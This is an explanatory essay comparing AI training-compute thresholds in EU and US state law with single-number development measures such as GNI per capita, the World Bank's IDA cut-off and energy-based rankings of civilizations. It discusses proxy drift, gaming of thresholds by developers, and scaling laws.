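# What the history of single-number development measures implies for AI compute thresholds

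## What is a compute threshold, and why compare it with a development index?

A compute threshold is an amount of computation used to train an AI model, above which the model or its developer is subject to extra legal requirements. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois each have one. Lawmakers intend these thresholds to identify frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, because such models might help someone build a weapon or carry out a large cyberattack, or might escape their developers' control.

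Governments sorted countries by a single number long before they used compute thresholds for AI. The World Bank groups countries by gross national income per person (GNI per capita) and uses an income cut-off to help decide which governments may borrow on its easiest terms. The United Nations Development Programme's Human Development Index combines income, schooling and life expectancy into one score. Some scholars have ranked civilizations by the energy they use.

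Officials use development indexes and compute thresholds for the same reason. They have to make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a country gets a loan or a developer must file a report, but they cannot directly measure how developed a country is or how dangerous a model is. So they choose a quantity that can be counted and that seems to rise and fall with development or danger, and they set a cutoff on that quantity.

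California's SB 53 defines both the harm it aims to prevent and the compute threshold it uses. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text in AGORA, defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The law defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on a broad data set) whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and nobody has to show that the model could hurt anyone. In its findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may also pose significant catastrophic risk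 in the future and may then need another law.

The reasons for using a count of operations are mostly practical. SB 53 requires a yearly review of its definitions, the first due by January 1, 2027, and the California Department of Technology has published the criteria it must consider. These include whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. A planned number of operations does well on all three, while a direct judgment of danger does badly on the first, because testers need a model to test, and probably on the other two as well.

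### Counting the operations

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts step by step as it works through data. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations the computer performs in that process. Most of these are floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic on numbers in a format like scientific notation. Training compute is measured in FLOP, the number of floating-point operations.

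A FLOP count is a total and not a speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a law and technology journal, likens it to the distance a car has traveled, as opposed to how fast the car can go. People mix the two up constantly. A report from a Washington think tank, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, expands the unit in the state laws as operations "per second", which would turn a rule about training runs into a rule about hardware. (Rules about hardware do exist. The American executive order that introduced compute thresholds also had a separate reporting line for computing clusters, and that one did use operations per second.)

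The number of operations a chip performs is its speed multiplied by its running time. Heim and Koessler use the example of one NVIDIA A100, a chip widely used for AI, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second on a common number format. At that rate, it performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. Reaching 10²⁶ in a week would take more than half a million of these chips, and more in practice, because chips seldom run at their rated peak.

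A developer can also estimate the total before switching anything on, from the size of the model and the amount of data. The usual formula is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments into which software chops text, that the model processes in training. The six comes from two stages of work. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies each parameter by some input and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations per parameter per token. To learn from the error, it works backward through the model and calculates how each parameter and each intermediate value contributed, which costs about twice as much, or four operations. The formula ignores some smaller terms, and it assumes a design in which every parameter takes part in processing every token.

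Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is 4 percent short of 10²⁶. Training the same model on 42 trillion tokens instead of 40 trillion would put it over that threshold. It would have passed the European threshold of 10²⁵ after a little more than 4 trillion tokens, about a tenth of the way through its training. Nothing in particular happens to the model at either point. Later fine-tuning could also push it past 10²⁶, since the state laws count fine-tuning compute, though Heim and Koessler would exclude it.

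Training compute is connected to danger through a series of links, each weaker than the last. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between training compute and a model's average prediction error. Models with lower error tend to be better at useful tasks. Greater ability can increase the potential for harm, because many skills have harmful uses and people rely more heavily on capable systems. Heim and Koessler, who favor compute thresholds, call compute "only a crude proxy for model capabilities" and a still cruder one for large-scale risk. They want it used as an initial filter to select models for closer examination, and other evidence used to decide which safeguards those models need.

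### The lines now in law

The figure of 10²⁶ comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required companies to notify the government about models above that threshold, report how they protected the models' parameters from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The number had caught on by the time the order was revoked, and CSIS traces the high thresholds in American state bills to it.

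Nobody seems to have derived 10²⁶ from a measured danger. Michelle Lopes Maldonado, in the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, finds no strong technical basis for the current definitions and notes that no model on the market had crossed 10²⁶ when the order appeared. Maldonado is arguing for a different kind of definition and so has a reason to emphasize this, but a threshold set above every existing model can only be a guess about future ones.

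The EU chose a figure ten times lower and gave it a different legal role. Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and the law presumes that it has them once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a provider may contest the presumption. According to Maldonado, the provider must show that the model's capabilities fall short of those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can amend the figure too,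 and Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported in April 2026 that experts and EU governments were urging it to do so.

The European Commission's guidelines also set a much lower threshold. They generally treat a model as "general-purpose" only if it is above 10²³ FLOP and can generate text, audio, images or video, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. Providers of such models must meet documentation and transparency requirements, and heavier duties begin at 10²⁵ FLOP.

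Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules by evaluating models, restricting access to the market and fining providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

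In the American states, the compute threshold alone determines which models are covered, and a developer can't get an exemption by showing that its model is harmless. Every developer with a model above 10²⁶ operations must publish a short transparency report when it releases the model and must report critical safety incidents. A second threshold, based on revenue, limits the more demanding duties to "large" developers, those whose annual revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. These developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, which sets out how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, and give the state regular summaries of the risks they find in using their own models internally.

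New York adopted this formula when it amended its RAISE Act. The first version also had a $100 million floor on the cost of compute and covered distilled models, smaller ones that learn from the outputs of larger ones. On March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed amendments that dropped both. The definitions in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now follow California's nearly word for word, as do those in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which became law in July 2026. Illinois also requires an independent audit every year, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the first state to do so. The table draws on a comparison of the state laws in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level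 Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | Line (training compute) | Main duties above the line | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP; provider may rebut | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | August 2, 2025; enforcement powers from August 2, 2026 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | All: transparency report, incident reports within 15 days. Revenue above $500 million: safety framework, summaries of risk assessments | January 1, 2026 |
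| New York RAISE Act (amended) | More than 10²⁶ operations | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours. Revenue above $500 million: also registration every two years | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ operations | As in New York. Revenue above $500 million: also yearly registration and a yearly independent audit | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
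| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | More than 10²⁶ operations | Notify the government, report security measures, share red-teaming results | October 2023 to January 2025 |

As of December 2026, only the European and Californian thresholds are binding, though more may follow. Maldonado notes that a bipartisan draft in the US House of Representatives, the Great American AI Act, uses the same 10²⁶ definition. Heim and Koessler mention an early draft of a Chinese AI law that used training compute as one criterion for "critical" AI.

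The choice of threshold makes a large difference for the model trained with 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Under EU law, its developer must notify the Commission and take on the full set of duties, or else argue that the model is less capable than its training compute suggests. The same model does not count as a frontier model under California law, regardless of its capabilities.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

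Training compute and GNI per capita are both scalar measures, which means they rank cases by a single number. When officials use them this way, they are also proxies, quantities measured in place of something harder to measure. Income is a proxy when it is used to judge how developed a country is or how much help it needs, but not when the question is how much income the country has.

The Human Development Index is a composite index, which means it weights and combines several indicators into a single number. It covers more than income does, but like income, it is a scalar measure, so anyone who uses it as a cut-off still has to choose a point on a scale.

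Using a proxy to make decisions can make it less reliable. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. "Goodhart's law" now usually refers to a later paraphrase, that a measure stops measuring well once it becomes a target.

Without a legal threshold, a developer chooses the size of a training run based on money, chips and deadlines, and that size carries some information about how capable the model will be. If runs above 10²⁶ operations required reports and audits, a developer planning a run of 1.05 × 10²⁶ would have a reason to trim it to just below the threshold and make up the lost capability in other ways, perhaps with better data. If enough developers did this, models just under the threshold would become more capable than their compute suggests, even if everyone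 reported their compute accurately. Compute would then be least informative about capability near the threshold, where the regulator's decision depends on it.

Heim and Koessler think compute thresholds hold up fairly well against evasion. For a given design and training method, a developer who cuts compute generally gets a weaker model, and a weaker model is mostly a safer one, so evading the threshold this way also removes some of the risk. That seems right, but it depends on the design and training method staying the same. A developer who can change those has other ways to get the capability back.

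### What the comparison can test

People who write about compute thresholds and people who write about development measures have worked largely separately. The work on compute thresholds comes mostly from AI policy researchers and lawyers. It is only a few years old, and Heim and Koessler still found it relatively scarce in 2024. Economists and statisticians have studied national income and its rivals for most of a century, and lenders, aid agencies and trade officials have based decisions on these measures for decades. Compute thresholds have almost no track record yet, but they pose a problem similar enough in form to make the record of the older measures worth studying. The lessons may not carry over, since a country and a training run are very different things to measure.

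The history of development measures suggests that proxies drift, meaning that the relation between a proxy and what it stands for changes over time. This can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. For example, a sum of money that was a comfortable income in 1990 no longer is. With compute, the most likely cause is rising algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a given amount of training compute produces. As methods improve, a run of 10²⁶ operations yields a better model than it used to. Heim and Koessler accept this and expect the change to be gradual. If they are right, and if regulators revise their thresholds on schedule, routine updates can correct for drift. Drift is a much more serious problem if the relation changes faster than a legislature or a commission can act.

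It also suggests that people game proxies, which means changing the number, or what goes into it, without a matching change in what the number stands for. Governments that gain or lose money at an income line have a motive to do this, as do developers near the 10²⁶ threshold. But a motive alone proves little, and supporting the claim requires cases where somebody moved the number because of the line. These are hard to establish, since a government may have good reasons to revise its national accounts, or a company to train a smaller model.

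Both the Human Development Index and proposals to regulate AI models by what they can do in tests rest on the hope that richer measures do better. Heim and Koessler agree that estimates of risk, tests of capability and "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for algorithmic efficiency) would all track danger more closely than raw compute does. They still use raw compute as the initial filter, because the alternatives are much harder to measure and a regulator cannot run capability tests on a model that does not exist yet. A richer measure could therefore be better than compute at ranking finished models by danger and still not help an official decide, before training starts, which developers to call.

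## How did energy and national income become measures of how advanced a society is?

In 1943 the American anthropologist Leslie White argued that a culture advances as its people harness more energy per person. Most of White's colleagues had given up ranking cultures by then, partly because earlier rankings tended to put the ranker's own society at the top. White thought ranking by energy could avoid this bias. Everything people do takes energy, and an observer can in principle measure it without favoring anyone's customs.

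White's essay, "Energy and the Evolution of Culture", uses the example of a man chopping wood. How much he cuts in an hour depends on how much energy he puts in and on how good his axe is. White generalized this to

E × T = P

where E is the energy expended in a given time, T is the technology for putting it to use, and P is the product. By 1949 White was writing it as E × T → C, with C for the degree of cultural development and E for the energy harnessed per person per year. For most of the human past, on this account, people had little more than their own muscles. Farming and herding gave them more energy to work with, and coal and oil gave them far more again. Better tools also helped, but White thought they could carry a society only so far before it needed a new source of energy.

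White had no way to measure cultural development (C) separately from energy (E) and tools (T), so it is hard to see what evidence could have counted against the law. T is also hard to measure because an axe and an irrigation ditch have no common unit. Only E can be readily counted, and White's later book, *Evolution of Culture*, kept harnessed energy as the indicator of progress. The historian Ian Morris also made energy one component of a composite index. Laws that set compute thresholds likewise count only training compute, which corresponds to E, and omit algorithmic efficiency, which corresponds to T.

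The Soviet astrophysicist Nikolai Kardashev also sorted civilizations by energy, but for a different purpose. Kardashev's 1964 paper, "Transmission of Information by Extraterrestrial Civilizations", has three types:

- Type I uses about as much power as humanity did in 1964, roughly 4 × 10¹² watts.
- Type II uses the whole output of its star, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts.
- Type III uses the output of its galaxy, about 4 × 10³⁷ watts.

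Kardashev's types are separated by a factor of 10¹⁴ and then a factor of 10¹¹. These large steps make more sense given that he was trying to work out whether radio astronomers could detect another civilization's signals. According to *The Kardashev scale*, an article on Space.com, most of his five-page paper concerns how powerful a signal would have to be for astronomers of the time to detect it from anywhere in the universe, and that power is also the cut-off for Type II. Universe Today adds that Kardashev thought the chance of detecting a Type I civilization was extremely small. Power mattered directly for this purpose, because a signal's strength depends on it. It became a proxy for progress when readers took the types as stages of development.

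The astronomer Carl Sagan later turned the types into a continuous score:

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

where P is power in watts. Sagan put Type I at 10¹⁶ watts, so the humanity of 1964, which Kardashev had used to define Type I, scores only about 0.66. Nothing about humanity's energy use had changed. Sagan had moved the line.

White's E and Kardashev's watts both measure an input. A town of drafty houses uses more energy than a town of insulated ones without keeping its people any warmer, so a scale that counts only energy ranks the drafty town as more advanced.

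### National income

Energy remained mostly a scholar's measure, while lenders and governments wrote income into their rules. National income began as an emergency statistic. In 1932 Senator Robert La Follette had the Senate direct the Commerce Department to estimate it for 1929 to 1931. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020), La Follette believed more federal spending would help end the Great Depression and wanted to know where it should go. Officials also remembered that a lack of data had made economic planning hard during the First World War.

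The U.S. Department of Commerce brought in Simon Kuznets, an economist at the private National Bureau of Economic Research, to run the study. The resulting report, *National Income, 1929-32*, reached the Senate in January 1934. It covers twelve branches of the economy, from agriculture to finance, and includes tables on the incomes of dentists, the salaries of city firemen and the earnings of movie theaters.

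Kuznets gave two totals and not one. "Income paid out" was what people received as wages, salaries, dividends, interest, rents and the withdrawals of business owners. "Income produced" also took account of what businesses kept or lost:

income produced = income paid out + business savings

During the Depression, many firms paid out more than they earned, so business savings were negative. As a result, income produced fell by about half between 1929 and 1932, while income paid out fell by about 40 percent. Both figures were right, and a senator who wanted to know how far the economy had shrunk had to decide which one answered the question. Kuznets (1934) also revised the estimates that the institute had published in January in a June bulletin, *National Income, 1929-1932*.

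Kuznets used the opening chapter of the Senate report to warn against reading too much into the totals. People like to reduce a complicated situation to one figure, and Kuznets thought this dangerous unless they state the criteria behind it. A total does not show how income is distributed, or how hard and unpleasant it was to earn. Kuznets concluded that one can scarcely infer a nation's welfare from its national income as the report defined it.

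Kuznets's objection to the number was limited. Although he knew the measure's limits well, he could also see why people would want to rank countries by it. *“National Income” in the Encyclopaedia Of the Social Sciences*, an excerpt on Columbia University Press's blog, summarizes an encyclopedia entry he wrote on the subject. In the entry, Kuznets allowed that national income seemed, at first sight, to show a country's economic strength, and that income per person could indicate its economic welfare.

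During the Second World War, American and British officials used national accounts to judge how much their economies could spare for the war. Afterwards, the administrators of the Marshall Plan, the American program of aid to Western Europe, wanted accounts they could compare across the countries receiving money. In 1950 the United Nations published income per person in US dollars for seventy countries, and in 1953 it issued a standard system of accounts. Once statisticians in different countries were using roughly the same system, anyone could divide each country's national income by its population, convert the result to dollars and rank the countries.

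Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces within its borders, eventually became the usual headline figure, although nobody had answered Kuznets's objections. This was probably because GDP was the only such measure available for many countries every year. The Human Development Index, the best-known alternative, did not appear until 1990.

### The World Bank's income lines

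The World Bank uses gross national income, which is GDP plus what a country's residents earn abroad, minus what foreigners earn inside it. To compare countries, the Bank divides this by population and converts it to dollars by its "Atlas" method, which averages exchange rates over three years so that a devaluation doesn't immediately make a country look poor. The Bank has used the current version of the method since 1989.

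Each July the Bank sorts economies into four classes by this figure. For fiscal year 2027 (July 1, 2026 to June 30, 2027), the dividing lines are $1,175, $4,635 and $14,375, according to the World Bank's *FY27 Updated Country Income Classification for Analytical Purposes* (2026). The first lines, for incomes in 1987, were $480, $1,940 and $6,000. According to the Bank, its staff looked for a stable relationship between income per person and measures of well-being such as infant mortality, then considered how much money the Bank had to lend. The lines therefore had some evidence behind them, though no break in the data required one at $480.

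Each year the Bank raises the lines for inflation only. It uses a weighted average of price changes in China, Japan, Britain, the United States and the euro area, and the dollar's exchange rate also affects the update. The Bank intends each line to keep the same purchasing power, however much the world's incomes grow.

Six countries moved up a World Bank income class in July 2026 and none moved down. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why* (2026) attributes Viet Nam's move to years of fast, export-led growth. The deciding factor for Togo was a census that cut the estimate of its population by 11.7 percent. With total income unchanged, that raises income per person by about 13 percent.

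The Bank calls these classes "analytical" because it uses them to group countries in its statistics, but they also affect lending and regulation. The Bank adds a surcharge to its ordinary loans for countries that stay above the high-income line for more than two years in a row, and it acknowledges that outside organizations use the classes for regulatory decisions. The Bank also has "operational" lines, which it uses to decide how to treat borrowers. The World Bank's *FY26 Per Capita Income Guidelines for Operational Purposes* (2025) lists them, and one, the line for "civil works preference", is the same as the low-income line. Governments of countries at or below that line, which was $1,135 in FY26, could favor their own contractors when taking bids for construction work that the Bank finances.

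| Line | GNI per capita | What follows above it |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | $1,175 | Lower-middle-income class |
| IDA operational cut-off | $1,365 | After more than two years, harder loan terms and a gradual exit from IDA |
| Lower-middle income | $4,635 | Upper-middle-income class |
| Graduation discussion | $7,855 (fiscal 2026) | Talks on ending ordinary World Bank loans |
| High income | $14,375 | High-income class; loan surcharge after more than two years |

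### The IDA cut-off

The closest precedent for a compute threshold is the $1,365 operational cut-off of the International Development Association (IDA), the part of the World Bank that gives grants and very cheap loans to poor countries. Its sister institution, the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD), lends to better-off governments on terms closer to the market's.

IDA's founding articles, from 1960, reserve its money for "less-developed areas" and bar it from lending where a country could get reasonable terms elsewhere. The Bank turned these phrases into two tests. A country should be relatively poor, meaning its GNI per capita is below the cut-off, and should not be creditworthy enough to borrow from IBRD. The income test only requires comparing two numbers. To judge creditworthiness, the Bank's staff weigh eight factors, including political risk, public debt and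 growth prospects, and they don't publish how they reach their answer.

The Bank introduced the operational cut-off in fiscal 1989, at $580. IDA already had a higher official ceiling, but its donors had not given enough to support every country below it, so the Bank adopted a lower one to ration the available money. The level reflected IDA's budget at least as much as any finding about when a country stops being poor. The Bank has since adjusted the cut-off for inflation in the same way as the income classes. In a footnote to the World Bank's *IDA20 Mid-Term Review* (2023), staff concede that GNI per capita "does not completely summarize a country's level of development" but defend it as a coherent indicator of relative poverty. Kuznets might have accepted that, since it is a much weaker claim than saying that GNI per capita measures welfare.

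Very little changes on the day a country's income crosses the line. If it stays above the line for more than two years but still isn't creditworthy, the Bank classes it as a "gap" country and lends to it on harder terms. If its government requests an assessment and IBRD finds it creditworthy, it becomes a "blend" country and can borrow from both IDA and IBRD. Finally it "graduates" and can borrow only from IBRD. The Bank has no formula for how long these steps should take.

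The World Bank's *IDA Terms* (2026) allows a rough estimate of what the harder terms cost. Suppose a government borrows $100 million and receives all of it at once. On regular terms it pays no interest, only a yearly service charge of 1.29 percent on what it still owes. It repays no principal for six years, then 4 percent of the principal a year until year 31. On blend terms, which gap countries also get, it pays 2.13 percent interest, starts repaying after five years, and finishes in year 25. Charges over the life of the loan come to about $24 million on regular terms and $32 million on blend terms. The extra $8 million is a real loss but not a drastic one. The poorest borrowers have more to lose. Those at risk of debt distress can get grants or 40-year credits with no charge at all, but only until their country becomes a gap country.

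Since 1987, IDA's loan agreements have also let it double the principal repayments on existing loans once a borrower is creditworthy and has been above the cut-off for three years running. By 2023 it had done so for eighteen countries, in each case after the country had graduated.

More countries now have access to IDA through exceptions than by having incomes below its cut-off. *A Better Outcome for the Poorest* (Mathiasen, Landers and Martinez, 2026) counts 78 countries with access, of which 47 were above the cut-off for fiscal 2026. Some are gap and blend countries that are slowly leaving IDA. Honduras last had an income below the cut-off in 2005. Others are small economies, which IDA has admitted since the 1980s because one hurricane or one bad tourist season can undo years of growth. This exception first covered small islands and now also covers countries such as Belize and Eswatini.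 Guyana, an oil producer with an income per person of $20,140, still has access.

Of the 46 countries that had graduated from IDA by 2023, 13 later returned, most of them between 1989 and 1994. Sri Lanka returned in December 2022, after its economy collapsed. Its income per person was $3,820, above the cut-off of $1,255, so the World Bank compared it with other IDA borrowers instead of applying the income test. Sri Lanka joined the upper-middle-income class in July 2026, and it had been on IDA's list of gap countries the year before.

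Mathiasen and colleagues think this flexibility has gone too far. Gap and blend countries received an average of 42 percent of IDA's money between fiscal 2020 and 2025, which they argue crowds out the poorest countries. They want firmer rules for moving countries on from IDA. The World Bank defends flexibility on the grounds that a country can remain fragile after its income passes the line. A return rate of 13 in 46 gives that some support, although most of those returns happened over thirty years ago. The World Bank's *IDA Financing* page now gives the tests as income below the cut-off "and/or" a lack of creditworthiness, which describes the practice fairly but is much looser than requiring a country to meet both.

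So at IDA, a country's income triggers a review, and officials decide the outcome on other grounds. Europe's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, which is only a presumption, works somewhat like this, unlike California's 10²⁶ FLOP threshold.

### Describing, ranking and triggering

Togo's income per person in 2025 was $1,350. That figure can be used to describe Togo's income, to rank Togo above a country with $1,340, or to test whether Togo is under the IDA cut-off. Togo is under it by $15.

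The effect of an error depends on how the figure is used. Suppose Togo's true income is $1,377, 2 percent higher than the $1,350 reported. The reported figure is still good enough as a description, and in a ranking Togo might change places with a neighbor or two. But the correction would put Togo above IDA's cutoff, and if it stayed there, its loans would eventually cost more. For a country with an income of $600, the figure could be off by half without changing how IDA treats it.

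A number that triggers a legal consequence can therefore be very rough over most of its range, as long as it is accurate near the threshold. The same is true of training compute. If a developer undercounted a run of 10²⁴ FLOP by a factor of five, its duties under the European and American laws would not change. But undercounting a run of 1.01 × 10²⁶ FLOP by 5 percent would put the model below California's threshold for frontier models.

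## How closely do these numbers follow the things they stand for?

An official can know a country's income or a model's training compute exactly and still make a bad decision if the number doesn't follow what the official cares about. Some of the best evidence that one number can stand for a great deal about a human society comes from Seshat, a large database of historical and archaeological records.

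### One dimension of social complexity

*Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2018) used Seshat to investigate an old dispute. Some scholars thought that the parts of a complex society develop together, so that a larger population comes with more officials, more writing and so on. Others thought complexity had several separate dimensions. Most historians had stopped looking for general patterns.

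The team chose 30 places, three in each of ten world regions. For each place they listed the polities (independent political units, from villages to empires) that had occupied it at hundred-year intervals, from the beginnings of farming to as late as 1900. Research assistants coded 51 variables for the resulting 414 polities, and historians and archaeologists checked the entries. The team combined the variables into nine "complexity characteristics". Three measure size: the polity's population, its territory and the population of its largest city. The other six are levels of hierarchy, specialized government, infrastructure, writing and record-keeping, the kinds of texts people wrote, and money.

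The team used principal component analysis to find out how many dimensions were needed to describe the nine characteristics. The data form a table with a row for each polity and a column for each characteristic. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the columns that preserves as much of the variation between rows as one score can. The second captures as much as possible of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component would capture about a ninth of the variation, or 11 percent, if the nine characteristics were unrelated, and all of it if they always rose and fell in step.

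The first component captured 77 percent of the variation in the nine characteristics. The team had expected to need two components, one for size and hierarchy and one for everything else, but all nine contributed about equally to the first.

Population alone would have worked nearly as well as the combined score, putting most of these polities in roughly the same order. Shin, Price and colleagues (2020) reanalyzed the same data in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, and in their figures a polity's population has a correlation of 0.93 with the combined score. Some of that correlation is built in, because population is one of the score's nine ingredients.

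The pattern also holds across world regions, though unevenly. Turchin and colleagues set aside one region at a time, fitted equations to the rest, and used them to predict each characteristic of that region's polities from their other characteristics. On their scale, 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The median score was 0.91 for North America and 0.08 for Southeast Asia. The team found that the lowest scores tended to come from regions with few polities, such as Southeast Asia, which had eight. But Europe had 43, more than any other region, and its median was only 0.53.

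The result also depends on what the team chose to count. The Aranda of Australia have intricate rules about who may marry whom, which the team accepts as a kind of complexity, but none of the nine characteristics covers them. The team doesn't treat a high score as a sign that a society is better.

Shin and colleagues show how much a figure like the 77 percent can leave out, though they don't dispute the figure itself. They give the example of a set of points along a regular wave. The first principal component runs down the length of the wave and captures 98 percent of the variation, so anyone who looked only at that component would think the points lay almost on a straight line.

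In the Seshat data, the second component accounts for 6 percent of the variation and also follows a wave. Polities with low scores mostly develop by growing in size. In the middle of the range, they mostly develop writing, texts and money, and after that they grow in size again. Polities also differ most from one another in the middle. Upper Egypt around 3600 BC and the Icelandic Commonwealth around AD 1000 have about the same score, but Iceland had a national assembly and no towns, and Upper Egypt had towns and no writing.

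Another reanalysis, *The two types of society*, sorts the polities into two broad groups joined by a cluster whose scores vary widely. Shin and colleagues suspect that a similar clumping in their own results comes from how the database samples history. Either way, a cut-off in the middle of the scale would separate some similar societies and put very different ones on the same side.

### Income and welfare

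Jones and Klenow (2016), in *Beyond GDP?*, asked how well income stands in for welfare. They combined consumption, leisure, length of life and inequality into a single measure of welfare, using a thought experiment in which someone compares living as a random person in France with living as a random person in the United States. If this person would be indifferent between the two countries once everyone's consumption in the United States was cut to 90 percent of its actual level, then French welfare is 90 percent of American welfare.

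Across 13 countries with detailed survey data, this welfare measure had a correlation of 0.98 with GDP per person. For roughly ranking countries by welfare, GDP is nearly as good and far easier to get. For a single country, GDP can be quite inaccurate, and the typical gap between the two measures was about 35 percent. France's GDP per person was 67 percent of the American figure, but its welfare was about 92 percent, because the French lived longer, worked less and had less inequality. South Africa had 16 percent of American GDP per person but only about 7 percent of American welfare.

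Some of the error runs in one direction, since many developing countries are further behind the United States in welfare than in income. If income overstated welfare by the same proportion in every poor country, the World Bank could correct for it by moving the cut-off. Moving the cut-off wouldn't correct errors that differ from country to country. Suppose these errors were also about 35 percent near the $1,365 cut-off for IDA, the Bank's fund for poor countries. Then a country with an income of $1,100 per person could easily be better off than one with $1,600, yet only the first would meet the fund's income test.

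### From compute to prediction error

For AI, three links connect training compute to danger: compute to prediction error, error to capability, and capability to risk. Heim and Koessler treat these links separately and note that none of the three correlations is perfect, but people often cite the evidence for one as if it covered all three.

The link between compute and prediction error has the best evidence. A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, and researchers measure its error, called loss, by how low a probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A scaling law describes the curve along which loss falls as compute grows. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, give a common form:

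L = c / C^γ + h

Here L is the loss and C is training compute. The constant h is the error that remains however much compute a developer uses, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers find h, c and γ by training models of several sizes and fitting the curve to the results. Developers use such curves to plan runs much larger than any they have tried.

If γ is 0.05, multiplying compute by ten cuts the removable part of the loss by about 11 percent, whether the increase is from 10²² to 10²³ FLOP or from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. Because the curve has no kink, a scaling law can support the idea that more compute means a better model, but a legislature can't use it to decide where to set a threshold.

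The constants also apply to a particular way of building and training models. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, points out that a new design can change the whole relationship, as happened when deep neural networks took over after 2012. Hooker also notes that other researchers have had trouble reproducing some published scaling results under slightly different assumptions. These are good reasons not to extend a curve too far, but they cast little doubt on the basic finding that more compute lowers the error for a given design.

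### From prediction error to capability

Regulators care about whether a model can write working malware or guide somebody through a laboratory procedure, not about loss for its own sake. The evidence on these abilities is more mixed. Hooker argues that researchers have only shown scaling laws to hold for loss, and that results on actual tasks are often inconsistent. Code generation has improved quite predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, but some other abilities have developed erratically.

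Heim and Koessler agree that performance doesn't always improve smoothly as models get larger. On a few tasks, larger models did worse than smaller ones, though on some of these, even larger models did better again. Abilities can also seem to appear suddenly. Some of those jumps may come from the scoring. If a math test gives credit only for the exact answer, a model whose answers get steadily closer will score zero for a long time and then start to pass.

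Scores on individual tasks are noisy, but combining them shows a clearer pattern. Ruan and colleagues collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. A family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer built with the same recipe. The first principal component captured nearly 80 percent of the variation in scores, and the first three captured about 97 percent. The first was roughly a weighted average of all the tests, so the team called it general capability.

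Within each family, general capability rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute, which accounted for more than 90 percent of the variation. But the line differed from family to family. The team writes the relationship as

S ≈ θ × log(C) + ν

where S is capability, and θ and ν take different values for each family. A law with one compute threshold for every developer in effect assumes that θ and ν are the same for everyone. Ruan and colleagues found that efficiency varied widely between families, which is why they set out to measure capability directly from test scores instead of inferring it from compute.

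Their models are old now, but newer data also have one main dimension. The research group Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score called the Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method, which places each model's ability and each test's difficulty on a common scale. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the scores behind the index. The first component captures about half the variation, and every benchmark counts positively toward it.

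Half is less than the 80 percent in the older study, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the index draws on many more tests, including playing games, operating a computer and solving research-level mathematics. The second component barely stood out from random noise. Models that scored high on it were good at long computer tasks and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Other researchers have found one main factor or three. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, the results differ partly because each study tests a different set of models.

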